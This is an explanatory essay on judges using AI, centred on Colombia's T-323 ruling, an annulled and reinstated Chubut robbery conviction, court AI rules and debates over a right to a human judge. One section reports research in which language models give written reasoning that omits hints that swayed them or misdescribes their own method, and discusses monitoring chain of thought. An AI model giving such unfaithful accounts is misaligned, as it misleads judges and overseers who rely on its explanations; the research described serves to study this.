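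When another member of staff began each question with "I am a labour judge of the Republic of Colombia", the answers dealt with Colombian law. The Court concluded that ChatGPT's answers changed over time and depended on the context it received. With only one attempt at each question, the test could not show whether the answers differed because ChatGPT had changed or by chance. But it showed that entering the judge's published questions would not reliably reproduce his answers.

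The first answer in the judgment was also wrong about the law. Law 1753 of 2015 is a national development plan, and the exemption comes from other rules. The judge had written that he had checked the information. The mistake did not affect the result, because Emilio did qualify for the exemption.

According to the judgment, the judge used AI to save drafting time, not to replace his decision. He told the Court under oath that he had decided the case before he consulted ChatGPT, and compared the tool to a library catalogue. He said he had disclosed using it so that the public could see where the text came from.

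### Why the judgment survived

In Colombia, due process includes the right to a "natural judge", the judge whom the law has assigned in advance to that kind of case. The Court held that this judge must be human. If an AI makes a decision without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid, however simple the case. A judge also violates due process by letting AI replace human reasoning in interpreting facts, assessing evidence or giving reasons. The Court calls this principle "non-substitution of human rationality".

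The Court found no violation in Emilio's case because the judge had reached a result by applying the rules and precedent to the facts before he turned to ChatGPT. It inferred this from the order of the written judgment and from his testimony. But a judge who had consulted ChatGPT first could have written the judgment in the same order. His account is believable here because the first judge and the earlier ruling both supported the same result. In a closer case, an appeal court would want a dated copy of the exchange and some record of what the judge thought before consulting ChatGPT.

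If the decision was already complete, ChatGPT's answers added little to it. The Court warned against "unnecessary and superfluous" arguments, which make judgments harder to understand. The judge still made the answers part of his grounds, including the wrong statute.

The Court listed twelve principles for using AI. Besides non-substitution, the most important for this case were:

- **Transparency.** Judges must tell the parties how and why they used AI, what its limits are and where its output appears in the decision, so that the parties can contest it.
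- **Responsibility.** Judges must have training in the tool and be able to account for the origin and suitability of what it produces.
- **Verification.** They must strictly check the sources and look for errors and bias.
- **Privacy.** They must protect personal and confidential information.

The judge met the privacy requirement but fell short on transparency and responsibility. The criticism on transparency seems harsh, since he had published every question and answer. The Court observed that judges' use of AI had come to light only when they declared it. It praised his "innovative and loyal" conduct, but another judge might conclude from the case that it is safer not to disclose using AI.

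The judge had protected Emilio's privacy by entering nothing about him into ChatGPT, so its answers could not address his family's circumstances. The Court found that the lower courts had ordered transport only to therapy, although Emilio also needed to see specialists and have tests, and it extended the order to cover those trips. The human judges had missed the need for them, and four general questions to ChatGPT about fees could not have revealed it.

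### Describing the law and deciding the case

The Court permits AI for managing cases and documents, for support such as finding case law, and for correcting or condensing texts. The tool must not create content, interpret facts or evidence, or solve the case. A person must check the output.

The Court also distinguishes descriptive questions from normative ones. Judges may ask a general chatbot what autism is or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, provided they treat the answer as risky information, but they may not ask it how to resolve a case.

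The Cartagena judge's second question, whether courts should grant such claims, was clearly normative. His first, whether the law exempts autistic children from fees, looks descriptive, but if it does, there is little left to decide about Emilio's fees. A description of a rule can settle a case when the result follows almost automatically from that rule.

The distinction works better when a judge has to balance interests. A chatbot could correctly describe the proportionality test in the expulsion case without assessing how serious the harm to the man's family would be. The Court treats balancing as work for a human judge. It notes that deciding whether evidence is lawful often requires judging proportionality, and says that ChatGPT 3.5's answers do not amount to reasoned legal balancing.

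### The rules of December 2024

The Court ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidance within four months. The council had recently surveyed more than 3,000 judicial staff, and 30% said they used AI at work while 91% wanted internal guidelines (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). Its rules, available in English as *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (Higher Council of the Judiciary, 2024), repeat the principle of non-substitution but permit more than the judgment appears to.

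| Task for AI | Judgment T-323 | Rules of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding case law | Allowed | Allowed, with detailed review |
| Summarising facts and testimony | May condense texts but not interpret facts or evidence | Allowed, with special care |
| Suggesting arguments | Apparently forbidden, as creating content | Allowed, with detailed review |
| Helping with the reasons | May help with wording and length | Allowed with special care, but not as the only basis |
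| Simulating possible decisions in the case | Apparently forbidden, as solving the case | Allowed, with special care |
| Assessing evidence | Forbidden | Forbidden |

"Special care" means paying particular attention to transparency, accountability and privacy. Under the rules, judges should also avoid using AI for value judgements and for solving legal problems. Yet simulating decisions in a particular case seems to require AI to solve a legal problem.

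Another difficulty is that a judge could comply with the rule against basing reasons or decisions "exclusively" on a tool's answers and still let the AI do most of the reasoning. For example, a judge who accepts a ten-page AI draft and adds a paragraph has not relied on it exclusively. The general ban on replacing a judge's reasoning should cover this, though a court would have to decide where help ends and replacement begins.

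The disclosure duty is more precise. When AI affects a decision on the merits, the judge must record the tool, model, provider, date, purpose and prompts, and mark any AI text that the judge reproduces or incorporates. This comes close to the demanding reading of reconstructable reasoning. A party could see, for example, that the judge had asked only for arguments against her claim. But an AI summary that the judge read and did not reproduce or incorporate could shape the judge's view without its text appearing anywhere in the file.

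The Cartagena judge would have had difficulty complying with these rules, under which judges should avoid free general chatbots. In his second question, he also asked for the solution to a legal problem. A Universidad de los Andes register lists the rules as mandatory and in force, but they do not specify what happens to a judgment when a judge breaks them.

### A summary of what Blanca said

Suppose a tool summarized Blanca's account as "The mother sometimes takes the child to therapy on foot." This is true, but it omits that Emilio often refuses to walk, which was one of Blanca's main reasons for requesting transport. A judge who read only the summary might think that transport was merely convenient.

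Under the Court's judgment, a tool may summarise the text if a person checks the result, but it may not interpret evidence. The Court also forbids judges from entering private case information into a privately owned AI. It was wary even of asking a tool to list the witnesses and the dates of their statements, because the judge might have to give it the evidence. ChatGPT therefore could not summarise Blanca's account, but perhaps a system owned by the courts could, and the Court encouraged the judiciary to build one.

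The December 2024 rules expressly permit summaries of testimony. Judges may use an outside tool, but may not enter personal data if the tool shares it, keeps it for its own use or trains on it. Guidelines issued in Quebec in 2026 are stricter and exclude AI from legal reasoning, evidence and the drafting of reasons. Read literally, they would require the judge to work through Blanca's account without AI. The EU's AI Act mostly imposes duties on high-risk systems instead of banning the use of AI for the task.

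The Colombian texts treat summarising evidence and assessing it as separate tasks, but the sentence about Blanca does some of both. Whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters, and what matters depends on the legal question. Emilio's refusal to walk hardly matters to the fees but is central to the transport claim.

Human review will not reliably catch this kind of error. A judge can check each statement in a summary against the original, but finding an omission requires reading the original in full, and then the summary has saved little time. The Court made a similar point when it warned that searching with AI and then verifying the results could increase a judge's workload.

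A court could reduce the risk by sending the summary to both sides before the judge relies on it. Blanca would probably notice at once that half of what she had said about walking was missing. This would help less when a party has no lawyer or cannot read well, and it would slow a procedure meant to be fast. Neither the Court's judgment nor the December rules require courts to do this.

### Drafts written before the decision

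The Cartagena judgment stood because the judge used ChatGPT after making his decision. A judge who reads a draft before deciding may start from its conclusion and not move far enough away from it, an effect called anchoring.

A later Colombian case involved a draft of this kind. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that lawyers for a man on trial for sexual offences against a child under 14 found a draft judgment in the digital file before the trial had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, sentenced him to 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and upheld the man's rights to due process and an impartial trial.

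A conviction drafted before the closing arguments would be troubling even if a person had written all of it. AI makes this more likely because a complete draft now takes almost no effort to produce, and a judge with a heavy caseload may be tempted to have one ready before the hearing.

No experiment seems to have measured how strongly AI drafts anchor judges. The nearest evidence, from the studies of similar-case searches and bail recommendations, is mixed. A draft may be harder to resist than a score because it comes with reasons and takes the judge extra work to reject.

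Wu and Lin suggest that judges in Chinese courts form a view before opening the AI tool. Judges who did this could also write down a provisional result and their main reasons for an appeal court to see. The December rules require judges to record the date they used AI, but not the view they held beforehand.

### Backlogs and law clerks

Supporters of AI assistance point out that delay also harms people. A child who needs therapy now may gain little from a carefully written judgment a year later. The Corte Constitucional accepted that court congestion keeps people from getting justice, but held that it does not excuse putting unchecked AI text into judgments. This is a good argument against careless use, but it is less convincing against a judge who checks the output and still saves time.

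Restrictive rules may also fail to stop judges from using AI. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (Meneceur, 2025) describes French court staff who discreetly use commercial tools to cope with growing workloads. If a court bans these tools without providing a good alternative, some staff will probably keep using them secretly, and the parties would lose the chance to challenge the output.

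The Constitutional Court itself depends on other people's summaries. It receives more than 3,400 *tutela* cases a day and selects some for review. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 567 hours a day. A system called Pretoria, which the Court gives as an example of acceptable AI, helps classify and search the cases, while trainees and judicial assistants record the main features of each on a form. An assistant, like a language model, can leave out an important fact.

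Judges in many countries have long relied on clerks to summarise files and draft judgments, so judges need not read every page themselves. If a judge who reads a clerk's summary is still the one deciding, the same should in principle be true of a judge who reads a model's. AI assistance can also be more open than a clerk's, since Colombian judges must disclose their prompts, while nobody normally publishes a judge's instructions to a clerk.

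But a judge has reasons to trust a clerk more. She can answer questions about her draft, owes the court confidentiality, and can lose her job for carelessness. She may also have attended the hearing. Her blind spots affect the cases of the judge she works for, whereas a widely used model could make the same kind of omission in thousands of cases. If it tended to drop details about claimants' daily lives, people like Blanca would be at a disadvantage in every court that used it.

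A model also has advantages. It can summarise the same file again from the insurer's point of view within minutes, and a judge can compare its summaries with a clerk's on a sample of old cases. Current models are also far better than ChatGPT 3.5, which cited the wrong statute, so the Court's findings about that version are weak evidence of how often a new one would make such a mistake. The Court said that its guidance would need reassessment as the technology developed.

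The comparison with clerks is a weaker defence of judges who sign drafts without considering them. A judge who does this with a clerk's draft has also handed over the decision, even though the rules on AI do not apply. Long practice may make this more familiar, but the parties still do not get the judge's own assessment of their case.

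## An Argentine conviction and whether its reasoning must be reconstructable

The Cartagena judge published his questions to ChatGPT, so Colombia's Constitutional Court could see what he had asked. A criminal judge in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia, did not disclose his use of AI, which came to light only because he left a line written by a chatbot in a judgment that sentenced a man to prison. In October 2025 an appeal court annulled the conviction because it could not tell who had done the reasoning. Five months later the province's highest court reversed that ruling, holding that courts review a judge's stated reasons, not how he came to write them. The two courts disagreed about whether reconstructable reasoning requires a record of how the decision was made.

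### The line above section IV

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in the town of Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Nearby cameras filmed a man in blue overalls and dark glasses getting out of a grey Renault Clio. A police officer who watched the footage said he recognised Raúl Payalef. An expert for the prosecution found the images too poor for a full comparison of measurements, but thought the man and the car closely resembled Payalef and his Clio. Defence witnesses said Payalef had been working outside the town.

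Payalef's lawyer asked the judge to exclude the two main pieces of evidence. The lawyer had seen no official record of how the police had extracted the videos, and the expert's report was dated later than the examination he had been invited to attend. The judge rejected both objections in section IV of his written judgment of 4 June 2025. He convicted Payalef of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

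A sentence directly above section IV of the judgment translates as "Here is section IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The judge had opened the judgment by promising plain language, so that the accused could follow and check the reasoning that led to the decision.

### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

The lawyer's appeal did not mention AI. The three appeal judges at the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel found the line themselves when they looked up the reasons he was challenging, as they explain in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). One of them, Martín Zacchino, considered whether a human assistant might have written it. He rejected the idea because the trial judge had no such assistant and because the line was in the "neutral" Spanish typical of chatbots. It used "aquí tienes", where an Argentine would normally write "acá tenés".

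All three voted to annul, with different emphases. Carina Estefanía thought that the judge had probably delegated the decision, and that someone who signed a judgment with that line in it could not have checked the text properly. Zacchino accepted that judges may use AI under the province's directives, but objected that he could not tell whether the judge had used it to tidy his own text or whether the program had devised the legal solution. Hernán Dal Verme compared reasons of unknown origin to a bare assertion, which the procedural code does not accept as a substitute for reasons.

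Dal Verme also asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property offences, and whether they had influenced its answer on the disputed evidence. This is the chamber's best point, because Section IV discussed only the extraction records and the date of the report. A reader could not have detected such an influence even by checking the stated grounds carefully.

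The line supports more than one account of what happened. "Re-edited" suggests that an earlier version existed, but the chatbot could have written that version too. The chamber suspected that the judge had removed citations to make the text look like his own, and objected that nobody could now check his sources. But he may equally have been removing the source markers that some chatbots add.

The verdict is a better clue. The judge announced it aloud at the end of the trial, before he issued his written reasons, and said then that he had dealt with both objections. If he had already rejected them, the chatbot probably supplied wording and not the decision, although he could also have consulted it before the verdict. The appeal judges examined the record of the hearing only to see whether it contained the missing reasons. Two of them, Dal Verme and Zacchino, quoted it differently. In Dal Verme's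 version the trial judge had found the two items "valid" (*válidos*), which makes sense, while in Zacchino's he had found them "several" (*varios*).

Zacchino also noticed that Section IV described the video as evidence that the prosecution had presented and played, when nobody had played it at the trial. He put this mistake in a footnote, although anyone could check it against the trial record without knowing who or what had written the sentence. The mistake was arguably more useful to Payalef than the question of authorship, because his lawyer had complained that the judge never saw the footage.

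The chamber ordered a new trial before another judge. The prosecution would not be allowed to play the video it had failed to show the first time, and Payalef could not receive a heavier sentence.

### The high court's answer

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, overturned the annulment in its ruling *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court's argument had four steps.

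1. Annulment is exceptional. It requires substantial damage to a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and uncertainty about how a judge prepared a decision is neither.
2. The AI directives bind judges, but a breach does not by itself invalidate a judgment.
3. An appeal court reviews whether the stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. The law does not require a judge to document the tools he used to reach them.
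4. Deliberation is secret. If judges had to account for every source they accepted or rejected, they would lose some of their independence.

Being unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote section IV therefore did not prove that a machine had replaced his judgement. In the high court's view, the chamber should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict.

The high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had issued its *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) two months before the judge signed. As the chamber summarised them, the directives prohibit delegating decisions to AI and require people to review its output and protect personal data. That summary includes no express duty to mention AI in a judgment. The chamber had inferred one from the principles of transparency and human control, but the high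 court did not share that inference.

The reversal did not settle whether Payalef was guilty. The annulment had left his objections to the evidence unanswered, so the high court sent them back to the chamber for new judges to decide. No decision by the new panel seems to have been published by early December 2026.

There also seems to be no published outcome of the chamber's request that the high court investigate the judge's use of AI. Chubut's judicial council shelved a misconduct complaint against him in November 2026, but the accusations listed in Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) concerned other matters.

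A court in another province ruled similarly when a lawyer made the same mistake. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), an appeal in Morón, in Buenos Aires province, contained fragments of the lawyer's exchange with a chatbot. The criminal appeal chamber held that using AI is not a separate ground for nullity, and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and on whether anyone suffered harm. That rule suits lawyers better than judges, because a lawyer only has to offer arguments for someone else to assess, whereas a defendant is entitled to a judge's own assessment.

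### Two judges who sign the same text

Suppose two judges sign identical judgments, with sound reasons, convicting a man of robbery. One spent two days on the evidence, wrote her reasons and had a chatbot improve the style. The other uploaded the file, asked for a conviction with reasons, and signed the result without reading it. Neither kept a record. By their own reasoning, the chamber would annul both judgments if it noticed the chatbot, and the high court would uphold both.

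The table extends the comparison to other situations. Some of the entries are inferences, since the courts had only one case before them.

| Situation | Esquel chamber | High court |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reasons and left no visible trace | Stands, because nobody finds out | Stands |
| Visible trace of AI, no record, sound reasons | Void | Stands |
| A record shows that the judge decided and checked an AI draft | Probably stands | Stands |
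| A record shows that AI decided, but the reasons are sound | Void | Unclear |
| The reasons contain a serious error | Open to challenge | Open to challenge |

The fourth row is unclear because two of the high court's principles conflict. The court held that judges cannot delegate their function and that AI may never be an independent source of decisions, which suggests that a judgment decided by AI should be void. But it also held that nobody may examine the deliberation. A defendant therefore has to prove that a machine replaced the judge without seeing the material that would show it, and would probably need a confession or another line left in the judgment by mistake.

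The chamber's position has the opposite weakness. It protects a defendant from hidden influences and from a judge who never considered his arguments, but mainly when the judge has been careless. Estefanía acknowledged that the chamber would not have discovered the use of AI without that one sentence. A judge who read her ruling could learn to keep a record, or to delete such sentences.

Annulment also burdens people who did nothing wrong. The victims and witnesses would have had to go through another trial, and many other judgments could be challenged on the same grounds. In Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, the administrative courts produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). Unless those courts kept good records, the chamber's approach would put many of these rulings in doubt, including those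 that a judge had checked thoroughly.

The high court was right that a missing record does not prove delegation. Its argument from secrecy is weaker. Secret deliberation lets judges think freely and change their minds without outside pressure, but a judge who types a question into a commercial chatbot has sent part of that deliberation to a private company. It would be strange to deny an appeal court access to an exchange that the company could store.

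Disclosure explains much of the contrast with Colombia. Giammalva Bonfigli notes in *Copiar y pegar* that the Esquel chamber and the Colombian court both relied on the right to a natural judge. The Colombian court upheld a judgment because the judge's account and the order of his reasoning persuaded it that he had decided before using AI. The Esquel appeal judges had no such account from the trial judge and did not ask for one before annulling his judgment.

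### What a record could have answered

Zacchino listed what he would have needed to know, including which program the judge had used, what case data he had entered and what instructions he had given it. A usable record would also include the output, the judge's changes to it and a note of his view before he used the program. Each item would have resolved one question in Payalef's case but left another unresolved.

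| Item in the record | What it could have shown | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and uploaded files | Whether the judge asked for editing or for a decision, and whether the chatbot saw the earlier convictions | Why he asked, or what he had tried in another tool |
| The full output | How much of section IV came from the chatbot | Whether he would have reached the same conclusion alone |
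| Program, version and time | Whether he used it before or after the spoken verdict | How the model arrived at its answer |
| Changes to the text | Whether he corrected anything and what the citations were | Whether he read carefully the parts he left alone |
| A dated note of his own view | What he thought before he saw the AI's text | Considerations he left out or did not notice |

The note is the easiest item to fake but may also be the most useful. A judge could write two lines after asking the chatbot and claim they came first, though a court system that timestamps entries would make this harder. Even an honest note might be too brief to help. But a note reading "extraction records: no harm shown; report date: normal practice" would have been good evidence that the judge had rejected Payalef's objections himself.

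Court rules differ on how much of this judges must keep. Colombia's require judges to record the tool, model, date and prompts when AI affects the merits. In the Argentine province of La Pampa, a new protocol requires judges to identify documents they produced with AI help, as El Diario de La Pampa reports in *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A defendant can learn from such a label that AI was used, but not whether the judge used it to correct a comma or delegated the decision to it. Dergarabedian (2026), in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría*, describes a broader gap in Argentina between having rules on AI and putting them into practice.

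A sealed record could meet part of the high court's concern about independence. The court system would automatically store a judge's exchanges with a chatbot, and an appeal court could open them only if there were a specific sign of delegation, such as a line of chatbot text left in the ruling or a description of something that never happened at the trial. Payalef's case had both signs. Judges' notes and conversations would stay private, and a defendant could not search every file in the hope of finding a mistake. The record would not help if a judge used a chatbot on his own phone.

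### Whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate

A complete record might also include the model's own explanation, such as the chain of reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Research from 2025 gives good reasons not to treat this reasoning as a transcript of how the model decided.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could infer that the hint had influenced it, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25%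 of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Payalef's earlier convictions could have worked like one of those hints. The chatbot might have treated the evidence more favourably because of them and then written several careful paragraphs about extraction records and dates.

Models also produce faulty explanations when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another and, separately, the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but well under 1% for the best reasoning models tested.

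In a third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

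However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning reveals more when the task is too hard to do without it. Analysing a long criminal file may be that hard, but a model could probably form a view on one dated report without writing anything down. All these experiments used models that have since been replaced, and none involved a judge's file, so the percentages do not transfer to courts. The experiments still show that an appeal court should not treat a model's explanation as proof of how it reached its answer.

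The instructions and the version number would be more useful, because an expert could then repeat the judge's request many times with and without the earlier convictions in the file. If the answers on the disputed evidence differed markedly, the convictions had probably mattered, whatever explanations the model produced. Klerman, Spamann and Klöhn used much the same method on human judges. This test would work only while the company still offered that version of the model, and it would show what usually influences the model, not what influenced the answer the judge received.

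### Reasons written after the decision

Defenders of the high court can reply that human reasons have the same defect. Federal judges in the Chicago experiments never mentioned the sympathy that apparently moved them. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants did not notice most of the swaps at the time, and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Choosing a photograph is far more trivial than convicting someone, but the experiment shows that people can easily give sincere reasons that cannot have guided their choice.

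The chamber's own authorities support this reply. Estefanía argued that judging is a human activity by quoting the American judge Jerome Frank, for whom the real work of judging is choosing the premises, and the Italian jurist Piero Calamandrei, who wrote that a judge joins law and fact "mysteriously" in the "sealed crucible of the spirit". But if Calamandrei is right, no appeal court has ever been able to trace a judge's reasoning in the way the chamber demanded, and it is hard to see why using a chatbot should make that necessary.

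The best answer to this comes from the Argentine lawyer Fernando Díaz Cantón, whom Zacchino quoted. Díaz Cantón writes that the duty to state reasons also affects how a judge forms them, because someone who knows he must justify a result has to think more critically from the start. On this view, written reasons are valuable even if they do not describe the judge's thoughts accurately. A judge who tries to explain why the missing extraction records did not matter may find that he cannot, and change his mind.

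If a chatbot can write a convincing justification for either result, the judge no longer has to try to write one. The finished text may be as good or better, but writing it no longer tests the decision. Losing that test is a stronger reason to care about process than the hope of reconstructing what went on in anyone's head. It also suggests that having a model write the reasons matters more than having it polish a judge's own draft, since a judge who wrote the draft has already done the difficult part. The Shenzhen judges who let a model write the reasons for a decision they have already made lose this check.

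### Judges who say they used AI

Some judges disclose their use of AI voluntarily. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax case, Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal decided a procedural dispute about the disclosure of documents. He wrote that he had used a version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat provided for judges to summarise the papers. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had checked them, and had not used AI for legal research. He thought the task was suitable for AI because he was deciding from written submissions and did not have to judge whether any witness was honest.

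McNall added that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a decision. He agreed with the high court in Chubut on this, but disclosed his use of AI anyway. His account would probably have satisfied the Esquel chamber that he made the decision himself. The parties still could not check the summaries for omissions, because he did not publish them or the instructions he had given.

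A judge may not know that there is AI use to disclose. The American federal judge Julien Neals, whose case the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel mentioned, had to replace a ruling that misstated the outcomes of real precedents and included quotations that did not appear in them. Lawyers in the case had found the errors by checking the text, so the ordinary review of stated grounds worked. Only months later, in reply to a senator, did Neals explain that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. If the quotations and outcomes had been correct, the intern's use of ChatGPT might never have come out.

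When disclosure is voluntary, judges also have a reason to stay silent, because admitting to AI use invites an appeal. Courts could reverse this incentive with a rule that disclosed and checked use of AI is never a ground of appeal in itself, but that a judge who conceals it must produce a record if signs of delegation appear. Such a rule would have given the Chubut judge a reason to mention the chatbot, and the chamber could have required the record before annulling his judgment.

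Without such a rule, much depends on the principle that whoever signs a judgment is responsible for it, which the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut stressed. That responsibility can be narrow in practice. American judges, for example, are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a fifteen-year-old girl without a hearing or anyone to represent her. A US litigant who believes a chatbot decided his case must therefore rely mainly on an appeal or a disciplinary complaint, and for either he would first have to find out that the judge had used one.

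## Dignity and the claimed right to a human judge

Raúl Payalef could not find out how far a chatbot had shaped the reasons for his conviction. A court could answer that complaint by announcing that software would decide the case, testing the software thoroughly and publishing its reasons. Some lawyers and philosophers think this would still wrong the defendant, because they believe a person is owed a human judge however good the machine is. Colombia's Constitutional Court takes this view, and Italian law reserves the decision to a judge. In most other places the right to a human judge is still a proposal. Its supporters rely on four arguments, and an AI system could address the concern behind one but not another.

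### Treating a person as an object

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. German constitutional lawyers derive a rule from this, the object formula, under which the state violates a person's dignity if it makes him a mere object of its actions. This rule supports a right to a human judge only if the state treats someone as a mere object when it lets software decide about him.

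That addition is doubtful. Speed cameras and automatic tax notices operate without anyone's attention, and few drivers feel degraded by a camera. Officials can also treat people as objects without any software. The Dutch tax authority, without using a risk score, stopped the benefits of 232 families because it suspected the agency they shared. Those parents needed a procedure in which the facts about them could change the result. Software could in principle provide one, so the object formula supports a right to individual attention more clearly than a right to a human.

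A defender of the right to a human judge can reply that respect is an attitude and that software has no attitudes. On this view, a judge who listens to a defendant and then sends him to prison has at least recognised him as a person. But a judge hearing the fortieth case of the day may not give the defendant that recognition, and although the state can enforce a right to a procedure, it can hardly enforce a right to a sincere attitude.

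### A judge who can understand

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron links dignity to rank. In his view, modern law gives everyone something like the high status that societies once gave to nobles. The right to a fair trial has a similar history. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, traces it in Poland to the privileges of the gentry, including one from 1422 that limited the king's power to take their property.

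According to Waldron, law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote this passage in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) when they set out the objection to AI judges. A mother who tells the court why her son cannot walk to therapy is arguing about how the law applies to her, and the court has to respond. The case for a human judge must also assume that only someone who understands her can respond and that AI cannot understand her.

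Górski makes a legal version of this argument. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine the parties' submissions properly, and he doubts that AI can do so. He accepts that an AI judge could be as independent as a human one, since upbringing, legal training and prejudice also "program" human judges. But he thinks AI cannot properly assess how the evidence in an unusual case fits together. He also thinks it cannot sense how much exaggeration the public tolerates in criticism, or when a court should step in because the political branches are failing.

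Górski presents his conclusion as based more on the meaning of a fair trial than on technical limits. But he qualifies his reasons with phrases such as "as matters stand", so they mainly concern what AI could do in 2023. Researchers could test one of these reasons by asking a model whether insults like those in *Titanic* go too far and comparing its answers with the public's.

Evidence about what AI cannot do goes out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which ungrammatical distracting text cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75% to 7%. Less than a decade later, GPT-5 read the whole file in Beatrice Parker's case and chose the expected law in all 200 runs.

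Other claims would remain even after any such improvement. Some legal scholars argue that AI differs from a judge in kind. They say it cannot know what a witness's distress is like because it has never been afraid or missed a parent, and that it belongs to no community whose sense of justice it could express. They add that it can produce results that fit a rule without being committed to the rule, much as a parrot can give a correct answer.

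It is less clear what these claims prove. Human judges often misread emotions, and no one can reliably check what a witness felt. A judge without children must rely on a father's description of how expulsion would affect him, as a model would. Some opponents of AI judges also accept that constitutions do not reserve the office for humans as an end in itself, and that whoever can do the work may hold it. AI is excluded by definition if the work requires having lived a human life, but otherwise the objection holds only until AI can do the work well enough.

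### Trading places with the defendant

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments based on AI's mistakes to weaken as the technology improved, so in 2019 they proposed an argument for human judges that did not depend on those mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A judge who sentences a thief could one day be on trial herself, and knowing this should make her approach the case with some humility. The argument assumes that citizens are equals, that equals may judge one another only on reciprocal terms, and that a machine can never be judged in turn.

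The claim about machines seems sound, since switching off a program is nothing like sending a father to prison. The demand for reciprocity is harder to defend, because many human judges do not meet it. In the expulsion case, the judge will normally be a citizen, whom the state cannot expel under that statute. Male judges also decide pregnancy discrimination claims, and sixty-year-old judges sentence teenagers.

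A defender of the reciprocity argument could say that the judge only needs to live under the same legal system and be able to imagine having been born abroad. But the argument then depends on the judge's imagination, and the Chicago experiments give little reason to trust judges' sympathies. Reciprocity can also come from the members of parliament who approve an AI judge, since they could later have to appear before it, although they never have to face the particular defendant. The argument has some force, but it may support juries better than it supports professional judges.

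### Someone to answer for the decision

When the state takes away someone's liberty or home, a person should have to explain the decision, accept criticism for it and, in serious cases, lose office over it. A program has no career or reputation to lose, however accurate it is.

However, the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who made it. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never sees, and a court president could answer for an AI system in the same way. The drawback is that such a person is far removed from individual cases. The minister can defend the policy, but she probably cannot explain why this man has to leave his children. A judge who had really reviewed his file could. If the review is weak, he has someone to complain about, but nobody has considered his case. This argument therefore supports giving a human real control over the result, perhaps at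 the end or on appeal.

### The case against the right

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh proposes to assess AI judges by the quality of their opinions. Evaluators would compare AI opinions with those of competent human judges without knowing which were which, and he argues that society should accept the AI if its opinions were at least as persuasive. He asks only whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges", a question Chen and colleagues quote. He reads the US Constitution as requiring human federal judges, so his argument is about what would be desirable, not about current American law.

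Volokh also quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably check a human judge for racial bias by giving her the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race. Software can be tested this way any number of times, which is a real advantage for defendants who suspect bias. The blind comparison is less convincing because it rewards persuasive writing. GPT-5.4's answers on the Turkish prisoner's printouts might have persuaded evaluators who did not know that it had left out the main argument for the ban.

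Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), finds no general justification for such a right. He thinks there are better remedies for inaccurate or poorly reasoned decisions, and that the evidence tentatively favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A risk tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 40 of every 100 people it rates at a 40% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq compares machines with judges as they are, and writes that human judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

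His alternative would help a low-risk defendant whom a judge jails because of a bad impression. It would help less at sentencing, because no later event shows what punishment an offender deserved, so that part of the sentence cannot be calibrated.

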